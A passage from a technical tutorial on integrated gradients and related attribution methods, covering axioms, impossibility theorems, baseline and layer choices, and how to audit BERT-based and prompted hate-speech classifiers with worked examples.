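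Without these restrictions, the claim is false if "path methods" means only methods that use monotone paths, on which each input moves in one direction, or averages over such paths. Friedman's theorem covers only these methods. Lundstrom and colleagues found that a method using a path that doubles back also satisfies all four axioms and can give scores that no average of monotone paths could produce.

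A non-monotone path can give an input a negative score even when raising that input never lowers the output. Suppose the output is the product hi, and the path goes once around the square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), then straight to (1, 1). On the loop, the score for i increases by 1 as i rises with h at 1, and the score for h decreases by 1 as h falls with i at 1. The other two sides add nothing. The straight segment adds 0.5 to each score, so the final scores are −0.5 for h and 1.5 for i, which sum to the correct total of 1. A negative score for h cannot occur here on a monotone path from 0 to 1.

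Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths of some kind, including paths that double back.

The argument from Symmetry also has a gap, which *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* identified in 2021. The axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values in the comment and equal values in the baseline. A method can therefore follow the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others and still satisfy the axiom.

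### Repairing the argument

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim about path methods by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, no input may get a negative score. This excludes the path around the square. They prove that, for functions with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, Linearity and Sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along kinks.

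An average over monotone paths is not always IG, so further axioms are needed to single IG out. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives four sets of axioms that do this.

One uniqueness result applies only to methods that use a single monotone path. Among these, IG is the only one that satisfies both Symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing the units of an input does not change its score. A temperature, for example, should get the same score in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. In a classifier, a developer could multiply one embedding coordinate by ten throughout, and adjust the network to compensate, without changing the attributions. Affine scale invariance requires a path method to use a path of the same shape for every input and baseline, so the path cannot be straight in some cases and curved in others.

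The remaining three do not assume a path. One adds proportionality to affine scale invariance, completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. This makes sense for investors who put different amounts into the same fund. The paper acknowledges that it looks less natural for attributions, and it is hard to see when a text classifier would depend only on the sum of its embedding values.

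Another uniqueness result uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares two input variables, possibly in different models. If the output always rises at least as fast with one variable as with the other, that variable's score divided by its change from the baseline must be at least as high. For smooth functions, IG is the only attribution method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, Linearity and Sensitivity (b). Extending the result to ReLU networks requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or adapting symmetric monotonicity to functions with kinks.

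The last starts from products of powers of the inputs and requires each input's score to be proportional to its exponent. For the output x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets 100/101 of the total and x₂ gets 1/101. A continuity condition extends this rule to all functions whose Taylor series approximate them. This class excludes ReLU networks.

These theorems restore a sense in which IG is unique, but their conclusion is convincing only to someone who has reason to accept the extra axioms. According to the paper, a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. Economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

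### Shapley values

The best-known alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the change in output from each switch over all possible orders. Each order corresponds to a monotone path with segments parallel to the axes, so the Shapley value is an average over path methods. It satisfies all six axioms in the table, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. Their uniqueness claim for integrated gradients covers only single-path methods.

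For min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley value is 1/2 for each. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from the baseline, and in each order the second input to switch raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. The two methods often agree when inputs are only present or absent. For 3h + i + 2hi, averaging the two orders gives 4 to h and 2 to i, the same as IG.

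IG and the Shapley value disagree on h²i, where IG gives 2/3 to h and 1/3 to i, and the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. The Shapley value uses the output only at points where every input has either its actual or its baseline value. With whole words as inputs, these points are versions of the comment with some words masked, so two classifiers that agree on all these versions get the same Shapley values. That is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for text, since an auditor rarely cares what a classifier does halfway between a mask and a word.

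Sundararajan and colleagues object that some combinations of input and baseline may be very different from the training data, which could distort the scores. This objection has some force for text, because a comment with half its words masked is odd, but points on the IG line are odd too. They also object to the amount of computation. A comment of 20 words has 2²⁰ masked versions, about a million, and an exact calculation requires running the model on all of them. Sampling the orders reduces the number of runs but makes the result approximate.

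### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The axioms describe how a method should divide a total, but an auditor usually wants to predict something from the result, such as whether the logit would fall if a word had less influence. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions that satisfy completeness and a form of Linearity can be useless for such predictions. Their theorem covers both IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

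Two functions of one input show the difficulty:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 3t − 2t²

Let t be the position of one word's vector on the line from the baseline, at t = 0, to the word itself, at t = 1. The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the word, so by completeness the input gets a score of 1 under each. But g peaks at 1.125 when t = 0.75 and then falls. At t = 1, the gradient of f is 1 and that of g is −1. If t increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g drops to 0.88. The score of 1 alone is therefore not enough to predict whether increasing t would raise or lower the function's value.

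The theorem turns this into a statement about hypothesis tests. It fixes an input, one of its features and an interval around that feature's value. Under the null hypothesis, the output follows one given curve as the feature varies within the interval. Under the alternative, it follows another. A test looks only at the attributions and either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps it, possibly with the help of a coin. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity, which has nothing to do with the axioms of that name, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every such test obeys

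specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, no test based on the attributions does better than rules that ignore them. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and always rejecting the null hypothesis gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The result has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by "linear".
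- The feature can take all the values in the interval and some beyond it, and the baseline lies outside the interval. If there are many baselines, only some of them need to.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either curve inside the interval and straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, while linear models do not.

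The proof constructs two models, one for each hypothesis, that have identical attributions. Each model is a sum of one-feature functions. Because the method is linear, a feature's score depends only on its own function. By completeness, that score is the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. The hypothesis fixes the function's behaviour inside the interval, but outside it the function can be a straight line of any slope, so it can have any value at the baseline. The feature can therefore be given any score without changing the function inside the interval, and the proof chooses the same score under both hypotheses. A test based on the attributions cannot distinguish the two models, so any gain in accuracy on one is an equal loss on the other.

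### Local behaviour and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to testing whether a very small change in a feature affects the output. For this task, the plain gradient can reach a specificity and a sensitivity of 1 if the interval is small enough, while IG and SHAP cannot do better than guessing. This reverses the ranking implied by Sensitivity (a). For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient of 0 correctly shows that a small change in x would not affect the output, while IG's score of 1 does not help determine this.

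They also consider spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The user wants to know whether the output changes at all when the feature varies within a given range. Again, no complete and linear method can guarantee better results than guessing. A score of 0 does not show that the model is insensitive to the feature. For example, 4t − 4t² is 0 at both t = 0 and t = 1, so the input scores 0, but the gradient at t = 1 is −4. The same limit applies to recourse, the question of whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result.

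The theorem is about gradual changes in one feature, whereas an auditor normally removes or replaces a whole word. If the words don't interact, IG is exactly right about removal. Each word's score equals the change in output when that word alone returns to its baseline value. With interactions, even the sign can be wrong. Suppose the logit is

f(h, i) = 5h + 3i − 4hi

With both words present, the logit is 4. Along the straight line, the gradient is 5 − 4α for the hostile word and 3 − 4α for the identity term, so IG gives them 3 and 1. Removing the identity term raises the logit from 4 to 5, so the term lowers the logit by 1 in this comment, although its score of +1 suggests that it pushes the comment towards a flag. In a comment without the hostile word, the same term adds 3, and the +1 is the average of these two effects. Shapley values are also 3 and 1 here, so switching to them would not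 help, but occlusion gives the identity term −1.

### How far the theorem reaches

A worst-case theorem does not measure how often attributions fail in practice, so "no better than guessing" does not mean that half of all IG scores mislead. The theorem compares the least favourable models in a rich class, and training may never produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of real data, or of the training procedure, may make attributions more informative.

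They offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. One is a calculation for the simple family axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at x = 1 the attribution and the gradient have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. But their proof uses a spread of baselines that average to 0, so the figure does not apply to IG with a single baseline. With a baseline of 0 and n = 2, IG gives a − 1 and the gradient is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 1, about 15% of the time.

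The other is a set of experiments in which Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The results also depended on IG's baseline, and the researchers had no way to know in advance which baseline would work. The experiments show that the failures occur in real networks as well as in theory. But none of the datasets contained text, and slightly changing one pixel is very different from replacing a word.

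In practice, they recommend defining the question precisely and testing the model on it directly. To test whether an output depends on a feature within a given range, one can try many values in that range and see whether the output changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never falsely detects an effect. The chance of missing a real effect shrinks with each query, provided there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one of their examples, with ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs of the model detect a real effect more than 90% of the time.

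Questions about words can take much less computation to answer. An auditor who wants to know what happens when "straight" replaces "gay" in one sentence needs two runs of the classifier, and no attribution can improve on the answer. But someone has to choose the words. In a long comment, IG can help the auditor decide which ones to replace first. The theorem does not make this use pointless, but it does mean that a low score does not prove a word is safe to skip.

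### Correlated words and retrained models

So far the classifier has stayed fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines how a ranking of features is affected when developers retrain the same model from a different random start. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, dated May 22, 2026. Its title page names no journal or conference, so it is best read as unreviewed. It concerns each feature's overall importance to a model, such as its average absolute attribution over many inputs, and not the scores for a single comment.

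The theorem rules out any feature ranking that is faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has more importance in the model. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties, a property unrelated to the axiom of completeness.

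The key assumption is what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, each is more important than the other in some trained model. Suppose that "Muslim" and "Islam" form such a group in a set of comments. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say "Muslim" above "Islam". If the ranking is stable, this order stays the same for every retrained model. But "Islam" is more important in some retrained model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

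The conclusion follows immediately from the assumption, so almost everything depends on whether the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does when the features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them, so that each order comes up half the time. For neural networks, they claim only that it holds if training tends to produce one dominant feature in each group. Real words are seldom interchangeable. "Muslim" and "Islam" differ in frequency and in the sentences where they occur, so their order may well be stable. Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

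They also report that 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed showed unstable attributions. Those rankings came from SHAP, so an auditor can't use the result to estimate how often IG rankings change in text classifiers. They also wrongly write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That theorem is about methods that have both properties, including IG.

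As a remedy, they propose averaging the importance scores over several retrained models and treating features as tied when the average can't separate them. They recommend at least 25 models, which they say reduces the rate of reversed rankings to below 1%. Training a large classifier 25 times takes a lot of compute, but even a few runs with different random starts would show whether a statement such as "the classifier relies more on 'Muslim' than on 'Islam'" describes the training data and method or only one set of weights. If the platform has deployed only that set, a ranking for it can still be correct, and that ranking is the one that matters for the comments the platform is flagging now.

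## Choosing the baseline, the output and the word score

An auditor who runs integrated gradients (IG) on BERT has to decide where to run the line from the baseline to the comment, which baseline to start from, which output to explain, and how to reduce each token's vector of scores to one number. The axioms leave almost all of these choices open, and the choices can change which word gets the highest score.

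### The layer

BERT's tokenizer replaces each token with an integer from a list of about 30,000. There is no token between 5,000 and 5,001, so the line from baseline to input has to run through vectors. In the smaller standard version of BERT, each token's vector has 768 numbers. BERT looks up the token's embedding, adds one vector for the token's position and another for the part of the input it belongs to, and applies layer normalization, which brings the result to a standard spread. The attention layers then mix information between tokens.

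Word scores should come from a point before the first attention layer. After that layer, the row for "gay" also contains information about the neighbouring words, so its score is no longer for the word alone. *LIG* (2026) applies IG inside the layers of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but it does so to trace how information moves between tokens.

If the baseline consists of real tokens in the same positions, the comment and the baseline have the same position vectors, which cancel in the difference x − x′. Interpolating only the token embeddings then gives the same scores as interpolating the summed embeddings. With a baseline of zeros, the two methods can give very different scores.

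### Why zeros can fail before layer normalization

Layer normalization replaces each of a token's numbers xᵢ with

(xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's 768 numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow, but they don't affect the argument. Doubling every number doubles the numerator and, because ε is so small, almost doubles the denominator, so the result hardly changes.

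If the line runs from zeros to the summed vectors that enter layer normalization, every point on it is a scaled-down copy of the comment, αx. Suppose σ is 0.05 and ε is 10⁻¹², its value in BERT's standard configuration. At the first of 50 steps, where α = 0.02, the scaled vector has a standard deviation of 0.001. That is a thousand times √ε, so the normalized vector matches the full comment's to within one part in a million. The rest of the network therefore receives practically the same input at all 50 points.

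A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the average gradient. This measures how much stretching the vector changes the output, which is almost not at all, so every token scores close to 0. The output changes from its baseline value to its value for the comment around α = √ε/σ = 0.00002, and a program would need about 100,000 evenly spaced steps to detect the change. The failure is immediately visible in the completeness gap, but an auditor who ranks tokens by the length of their score vectors could miss it, because the lengths are not 0. This ranking is the same as the one given by gradient times value at the comment, so averaging along the line has added nothing.

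Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that a fraction ε/(σ² + ε) of the total of gradient times value remains after backpropagation through layer normalization, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the numbers above. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved that the total approaches 0 as ε does, and extended the result to IG with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps. In their deletion test on an image transformer, where higher scores are better, IG with 50 steps averaged 36.6, gradient times value 37.0 and a random ranking 26.9. These scores fit the argument, but image transformers apply normalization at a different point than BERT does. The conclusion about BERT's embedding layer is an inference from the formula, and neither group tested it.

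The argument also holds only if the scaled vector goes straight into normalization. If only the token embeddings start from zero, the position vectors keep their full size and the direction of the sum changes along the line. Many newer language models normalize a copy of the vector and add the result back to the original, so rescaling still affects later layers. For BERT, the simplest fix is to interpolate after the first normalization. Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients, but the resulting gradients are not the classifier's own, so IG's guarantees don't apply.

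### What should stand for a missing word

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a vector of zeros as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and a zero vector is the extreme case. They acknowledged that it is not a valid input. They also advised developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is near zero and that the baseline contains no signal.

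The advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output was written for outputs between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so when the output is a logit, the baseline should instead be an input that the classifier rates as non-toxic. The comment "I am gay" had a logit of 2.38 in Liu and Avci's network. With a baseline logit of −3, the word scores would add up to 5.38. With a baseline logit of 2, they would add up to only 0.38, and the word responsible for the flag could look unimportant.

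The [PAD] token fills short comments up to a fixed length. BERT normally ignores it, so training does little to determine its vector. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the vector could therefore lie close to some words and far from others. If an auditor uses [PAD] as the baseline, the program must keep the original comment's attention mask, the list of positions BERT attends to. Otherwise BERT ignores the positions that hold the baseline.

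[UNK] stands for characters that the tokenizer doesn't recognise. It is a real input, but it can carry meaning. If unusual symbols often accompany abuse on a platform, the classifier may have learned to associate [UNK] with abuse. The average embedding is attractive because it has a smaller mean squared distance to the words than any other single point. But it isn't a word either, and its position depends on whether the average is taken over the vocabulary, where rare tokens count as much as common ones, or over actual comments.

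[MASK] is the best-justified baseline for models like BERT. Their initial training hides words behind this token and has the model predict them, so the model has seen many texts with a word missing. Enguehard found that replacing [PAD] with [MASK] on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, raised the comprehensiveness of IG from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT, from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT, a smaller version, and from 0.227 to 0.405 for RoBERTa, a variant with a different training recipe. Some of this gain may come from the test, because a deletion test favours scores computed from a [MASK] baseline if it also replaces the removed words with [MASK].

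A text of only [MASK] tokens is still unusual input for the model, especially when it is short. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that a model's output on such texts was 1.36 for one token, 0.48 for ten and between 0.05 and 0.08 for 25 or more. With [PAD] tokens, the output stayed well above zero, between 0.69 and 1.40. Many abusive comments are short, so the baseline output needs checking at each comment length.

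The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP*, a guide for practitioners, warns that the baseline substantially affects the scores and that the best choice depends on the domain. An auditor can start with [MASK] as the baseline and repeat the calculation with another. If "gay" ranks first in both runs, the finding doesn't depend on one arbitrary vector, but if it ranks first in only one, the auditor should report that.

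### Logit or probability

One reason to explain the probability is that a platform's threshold usually applies to it. However, the probability changes little when the logit is very low or very high, so IG on the probability depends mostly on the gradients in the middle of the probability's range, even though IG averages along the whole line. Suppose the logit rises steadily from −4 at the baseline to 6 at the comment. The probability rises by 0.98, of which 0.80 falls within the 44% of the line where the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, the words' shares are the same for both outputs, but otherwise they can differ.

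The logit also makes comments easier to compare. Raising a logit from 6 to 9 adds only 0.002 to the probability. Measured by probability, a word that adds 3 to the logit therefore looks negligible in a comment that already scores very high, although it could change the classification of a milder one. An auditor is usually better off explaining the logit and printing the probability next to it.

If a classifier has separate raw scores for "toxic" and "not toxic", explaining the "toxic" score alone is a mistake. IG would then give a word an attribution of 1 for raising both scores by 1, even though the logit, which is the difference between them, stays the same.

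Software often computes word scores for whichever label the model predicts, as Sanyal and Ren did. A positive score can then mean that a word supports "toxic" in one comment and "not toxic" in another. To compare the scores of "gay" across comments, one has to compute them for the toxic logit every time.

### One number per word

Summing a token's 768 signed scores preserves completeness. Taking the mean instead divides every token's score by 768, so the ranking stays the same but the scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline.

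The L2 norm, the length of the score vector, is more harmful. It is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, so it is never negative. It therefore can't distinguish a word that raises the toxicity score from one that lowers it, such as "wrong" in a comment that calls a racist claim wrong. The norm can also be large when the scores nearly cancel in the sum. With three numbers per token, scores of 0.9, −0.9 and 0.1 have a norm of 1.28 and a sum of 0.1, while scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 have a norm of 0.54 and a sum of 0.9. The norm would rank the first token higher, although it contributed a ninth as much as the second.

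The norm also depends on the axes of the embedding space, which are arbitrary. Suppose a token differs from the baseline by (1, 1) and the average gradient is (1, −1). The scores for the two dimensions are 1 and −1, with a sum of 0 and a norm of 1.41. Rotating the embedding space by 45 degrees and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the classifier's output unchanged, but the difference becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient (0, −1.41). Both scores are now 0, so the norm falls to 0 while the sum stays the same. An auditor can still use the norm alongside the signed score to find tokens whose positive and negative parts cancel.

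Some methods, including Enguehard's, then divide all the scores in a comment by a common factor. This keeps the ranking of words within the comment but removes the difference between a comment with a large total score and one with a total near zero. An audit that compares comments needs the undivided scores.

Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, which may get quite different scores. In one of Enguehard's examples, a review calls a film "junk food cinema at its greasiest". IG highlighted "gr" and another method highlighted "ea", so the methods seem to disagree even though both pieces belong to "greasiest". Adding the pieces' scores preserves the total, unlike taking only the largest or the first, and averaging them makes long words look weaker. The individual scores are also worth keeping. If a tokenizer splits "homophobic" into "homo" and "phobic", a high score on "homo" suggests that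 the classifier may be reacting to an insult inside a word that criticises prejudice.

BERT also adds [CLS] at the start of a comment and [SEP] at the end, and the classifier usually computes its output from the final vector of [CLS]. If the baseline replaces these tokens, they can receive part of the score, although no user wrote them. If the baseline keeps them, they score exactly 0, and the whole difference between the outputs for the comment and the baseline is divided among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in the baseline for their translation system. Scoring these tokens and then deleting them from the results is worse, because the remaining scores no longer add up to the difference in output.

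The completeness gap shows how many steps are needed, and using many more does little to improve the word ranking. When Sanyal and Ren went from 30 to 300 steps on DistilBERT, the average gap fell from 3.4% to 0.7%, but the log-odds score hardly changed, from −0.950 to −0.940. This score is the average change in the log probability of the predicted label when the top 20% of words are masked, and more negative is better. The test uses only the ranking, so it provides little evidence about how many steps an auditor needs to report the sizes of word scores.

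### Points between words

BERT's vocabulary is about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, so the straight line from [MASK] to "gay" almost certainly passes through no other word's embedding. No text produces the vectors in between, so the network was never trained to give sensible outputs for them.

Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance from the points on IG's line to the nearest word. On SST2 it was 0.302 for BERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa. For each word in the comment, their Discretized IG builds a path closer to the vocabulary as follows:

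1. List the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Adjust each neighbour so that all its numbers lie between those of the word and those of the baseline. Numbers that already do so stay as they are. The others move to a value 1/m of the way from the word to the baseline, where m is the number of points.
3. Pick one neighbour. The "greedy" rule picks the one that needed the smallest adjustment, and the "max count" rule picks the one with the most numbers that needed none.
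4. Add the adjusted vector to the path, and continue the search from the neighbour that produced it until the path has m points.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the change to the next point, and add up the results.

For example, suppose a word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), m = 4 and a neighbour is at (3, 5). The 3 lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. The 5 doesn't lie between 0 and 2, so it becomes 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. The path goes through (3, 1.5), which is not a word either. On BERT, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.302 to 0.249 with the greedy rule and to 0.173 with the other rule.

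With [PAD] as the baseline, Discretized IG beat IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. But closeness to words is a doubtful explanation for this. Sanyal and Ren tried a version that picked its neighbours at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, this improved DistilBERT's log-odds score from −0.446 to −0.834, and the careful search only reached −0.878. Their correlations between distance and log-odds score ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, each computed from just three methods.

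Discretized IG also makes numerical errors harder to control. Adding points makes the path pass through more words instead of refining it, and the average gap grew from 2.3% with 10 points to 11.0% with 300. Inserting midpoints between neighbouring points reduces the gap but adds more points that lie between words.

Sinha Roy and Kundu noticed that the path in Discretized IG can stray far from both ends. Their Uniform Discretized IG places equally spaced points on the straight line, looks for a word near each point, and then adjusts that word's numbers as Sanyal and Ren do. This keeps the path close to the line. The median gap for BERT on SST2 fell from 44% with Discretized IG to 26%, still far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues advised. With 30 steps, the method took six times as long as IG.

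They report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for their method with DistilBERT on SST2, against 0.248 for IG. The comparison is unfair to IG, because the IG figures are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], while the new method started from [MASK]. Enguehard got 0.445 for ordinary IG with [MASK]. The experiments may differ in other details, but these numbers are not evidence that the more complicated path helped.

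### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard objects to the straight line for a different reason. It moves all the words towards the baseline together, so the network processes sentences in which every word is partly replaced, and their meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential IG instead scores each word while keeping the others intact. It replaces the word with [MASK], follows a straight line from the masked sentence to the original, and adds up the scores of the numbers in the word's embedding. After doing this for every word, it divides all the scores by a common norm.

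These are the results for BERT on SST2. Higher comprehensiveness is better, and so is lower rationale sufficiency.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, [MASK] | Comprehensiveness, [PAD] | Rationale sufficiency, [MASK] | Rationale sufficiency, [PAD] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.345 | 0.235 | 0.352 | 0.398 |
| Discretized IG | 0.287 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.374 |
| Sequential IG | 0.392 | 0.393 | 0.312 | 0.331 |

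Sequential IG does best in every column, and its results barely depend on the baseline. Discretized IG scores better than ordinary IG on comprehensiveness with [PAD] but worse with [MASK]. Elsewhere, ordinary IG did better than Sequential IG on IMDB with RoBERTa and [MASK], reaching 0.441 against 0.404. All the datasets were English film reviews, so the ranking may not hold for hate speech.

Sequential IG needs a separate line for every word. An SST2 sentence has about 25 words, so with the same number of steps Sequential IG takes about 25 times as long as IG. Enguehard needed about five days per model to explain the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa on 2,000 IMDB reviews with one graphics processor. Sequential IG with 10 steps per word takes about as long as IG with 250 steps, and it still had a higher comprehensiveness on SST2 (0.373 compared with 0.352).

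Nearly all of this computation is unnecessary. Enguehard states a completeness property for each word:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The left side adds up the scores of word i over its embedding dimensions j. On the right, x is the original sentence and x̄ⁱ is the same sentence with word i masked, so the right side is the change in output when word i is masked, which is its occlusion score. A word's exact Sequential IG score therefore equals its occlusion score before the division by the norm, and dividing every word's score by the same norm doesn't change the ranking. For a sentence of 25 words, occlusion takes 26 runs of the classifier and no gradients, while Sequential IG with 50 steps takes 1,250 gradient calculations to approximate the same scores.

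The equivalence explains much of the table. Comprehensiveness is a deletion test, so a method that ranks words by the effect of deleting them should do well on it. The equivalence also means Sequential IG has the weaknesses of occlusion. It can count joint effects more than once, and it can give two slurs a score of 0 each when either alone is enough for a flag. Enguehard reports that the scores for BERT missed the overall change in output by 4.82 on average, and more steps would not close that gap.

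For an audit, this suggests running both ordinary IG with [MASK] and plain occlusion, then looking for words where their results disagree. Sequential IG only adds a breakdown of each word's score across its embedding dimensions, which an auditor doesn't need.

### Prompted language models

A language model that moderates by prompt has a logit for every token it could produce next, and no single toxicity score. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the natural output to explain is the difference at the position where the answer begins:

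F = logit("yes") − logit("no")

If the logits of "yes" and "no" are 14.2 and 12.0, their difference F is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for "yes" when "no" is the only alternative. A word that raises both logits by 5 leaves F unchanged, which is correct because the word favors neither answer. If the output were the logit of "yes" alone, that word would get a score of 5. The probability of "yes" is also a flawed output because it falls when the model becomes more likely to write "Yes" with a capital letter. An auditor should therefore check that the two chosen tokens take up most of the probability. If several spellings are common, the auditor can add up the probabilities of the spellings of each answer and use the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums as the output.

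The instructions should be identical in the input and the baseline. They then score 0, and the scores of the comment's words add up to the difference between the output for the real comment and the output for a blank one. If the baseline blanks out the instructions too, much of the score may go to the definition of hate speech, and the baseline no longer contains a question for the model to answer. A separate run that keeps the comment fixed and varies the instructions can test whether the instructions cause problems, for example because they list "Muslim" among their examples.

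Most of these models have no [MASK] token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or [PAD] instead. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, used the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline, with 20 steps. That token normally marks the end of a text, so a comment made up of such tokens may itself affect the model's output. It makes sense to compare that output with the model's output for an empty comment.

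Models that reason in writing before they answer are harder to explain. The reasoning may already contain the verdict before the model writes "yes", and Wang and colleagues found that when it does, the reasoning gets most of the attribution. Discarding the reasoning's share doesn't help, because the reasoning was itself based on the comment.

Walker and Ewetz trace the influence further back. Every token the model generates is a choice from the vocabulary, so IG or another method can attribute each one to all the tokens before it. They set negative scores to 0, scale the rest so that the influences on each generated token sum to 1, and multiply along the chains that lead back to the prompt. Suppose the answer depends 0.1 on the comment and 0.9 on one sentence of reasoning, and that sentence depends 0.6 on the comment and 0.4 on the instructions. The comment's total influence is 0.1 + 0.9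 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the instructions get 0.36. Direct influence alone would give the comment 0.1 and the instructions nothing.

They tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using tasks such as multi-step arithmetic and questions about long texts. It improved the deletion scores in every comparison they report. With IG on Llama 3 8B, the score for long texts fell from 0.474 to 0.412, where lower is better. But replacing one sentence at a time and measuring the change in the output scored 0.341 without tracing and 0.307 with it. The deletion test favours that method because both replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, but the difference is still large enough to make IG a doubtful first choice for long prompts.

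Setting negative scores to 0 also discards the score of every word that made a flag less likely, and the results no longer divide up a logit. An auditor who wants to know how "gay" affects a reasoning model's verdict can change the word, have the model redo its reasoning several times, and compare how often it answers "yes". This comparison includes the word's influence through the reasoning, which no attribution can capture if the reasoning is held fixed.

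### Settings to report

Except for the last row, the suggestions below are for a classifier built on BERT. They are starting points, and an auditor can check them by planting a known shortcut in a copy of the classifier and seeing whether it shows up in the scores.

| Setting | Suggested choice | What the audit should state |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Embeddings after the first normalization | Where the line runs |
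| Baseline | [MASK] for each token of the comment, then a second baseline as a check | Both baselines and the output at each |
| Output | Toxic minus non-toxic raw score | The output and which direction is positive |
| Path and steps | Straight line, with more steps until the gap is small | Number and placement of steps, and the gap |
| Word score | Signed sum over embedding numbers and word pieces | Any rescaling of the scores |
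| Special tokens | Same in comment and baseline | Which tokens stayed fixed |
| Prompted model | Difference between the two answers' logits, instructions fixed | Full prompt, answer tokens and treatment of reasoning |

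## Explaining phrases and context instead of single words

"It is wrong to call gay people [slur]" is counter-speech, meaning speech that objects to abuse, but it contains a slur and an identity term. "It is not wrong to call gay people [slur]" defends the insult, "He called gay people [slur], a witness said" reports it, and the writer of "We gay people call ourselves [slur]" may be reclaiming the word. "Gay people should stay away from my children" is hostile but contains no abusive words. Moderators judge these sentences by how the words combine, and an auditor wants to know whether the classifier does too.

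One score per word often can't settle that. Let s be 1 if the slur is present, let w be 1 if "wrong" is present, and ignore the other words. Here are two invented classifiers:

f(w, s) = 4s − 3ws

g(w, s) = 2.5s − 1.5w

The word "wrong" lowers the logit in f only when the comment also contains a slur, whereas in g it lowers the logit of every comment it appears in. Both give the original sentence a logit of 1, and integrated gradients (IG) attributes 2.5 to the slur and −1.5 to "wrong" in both.

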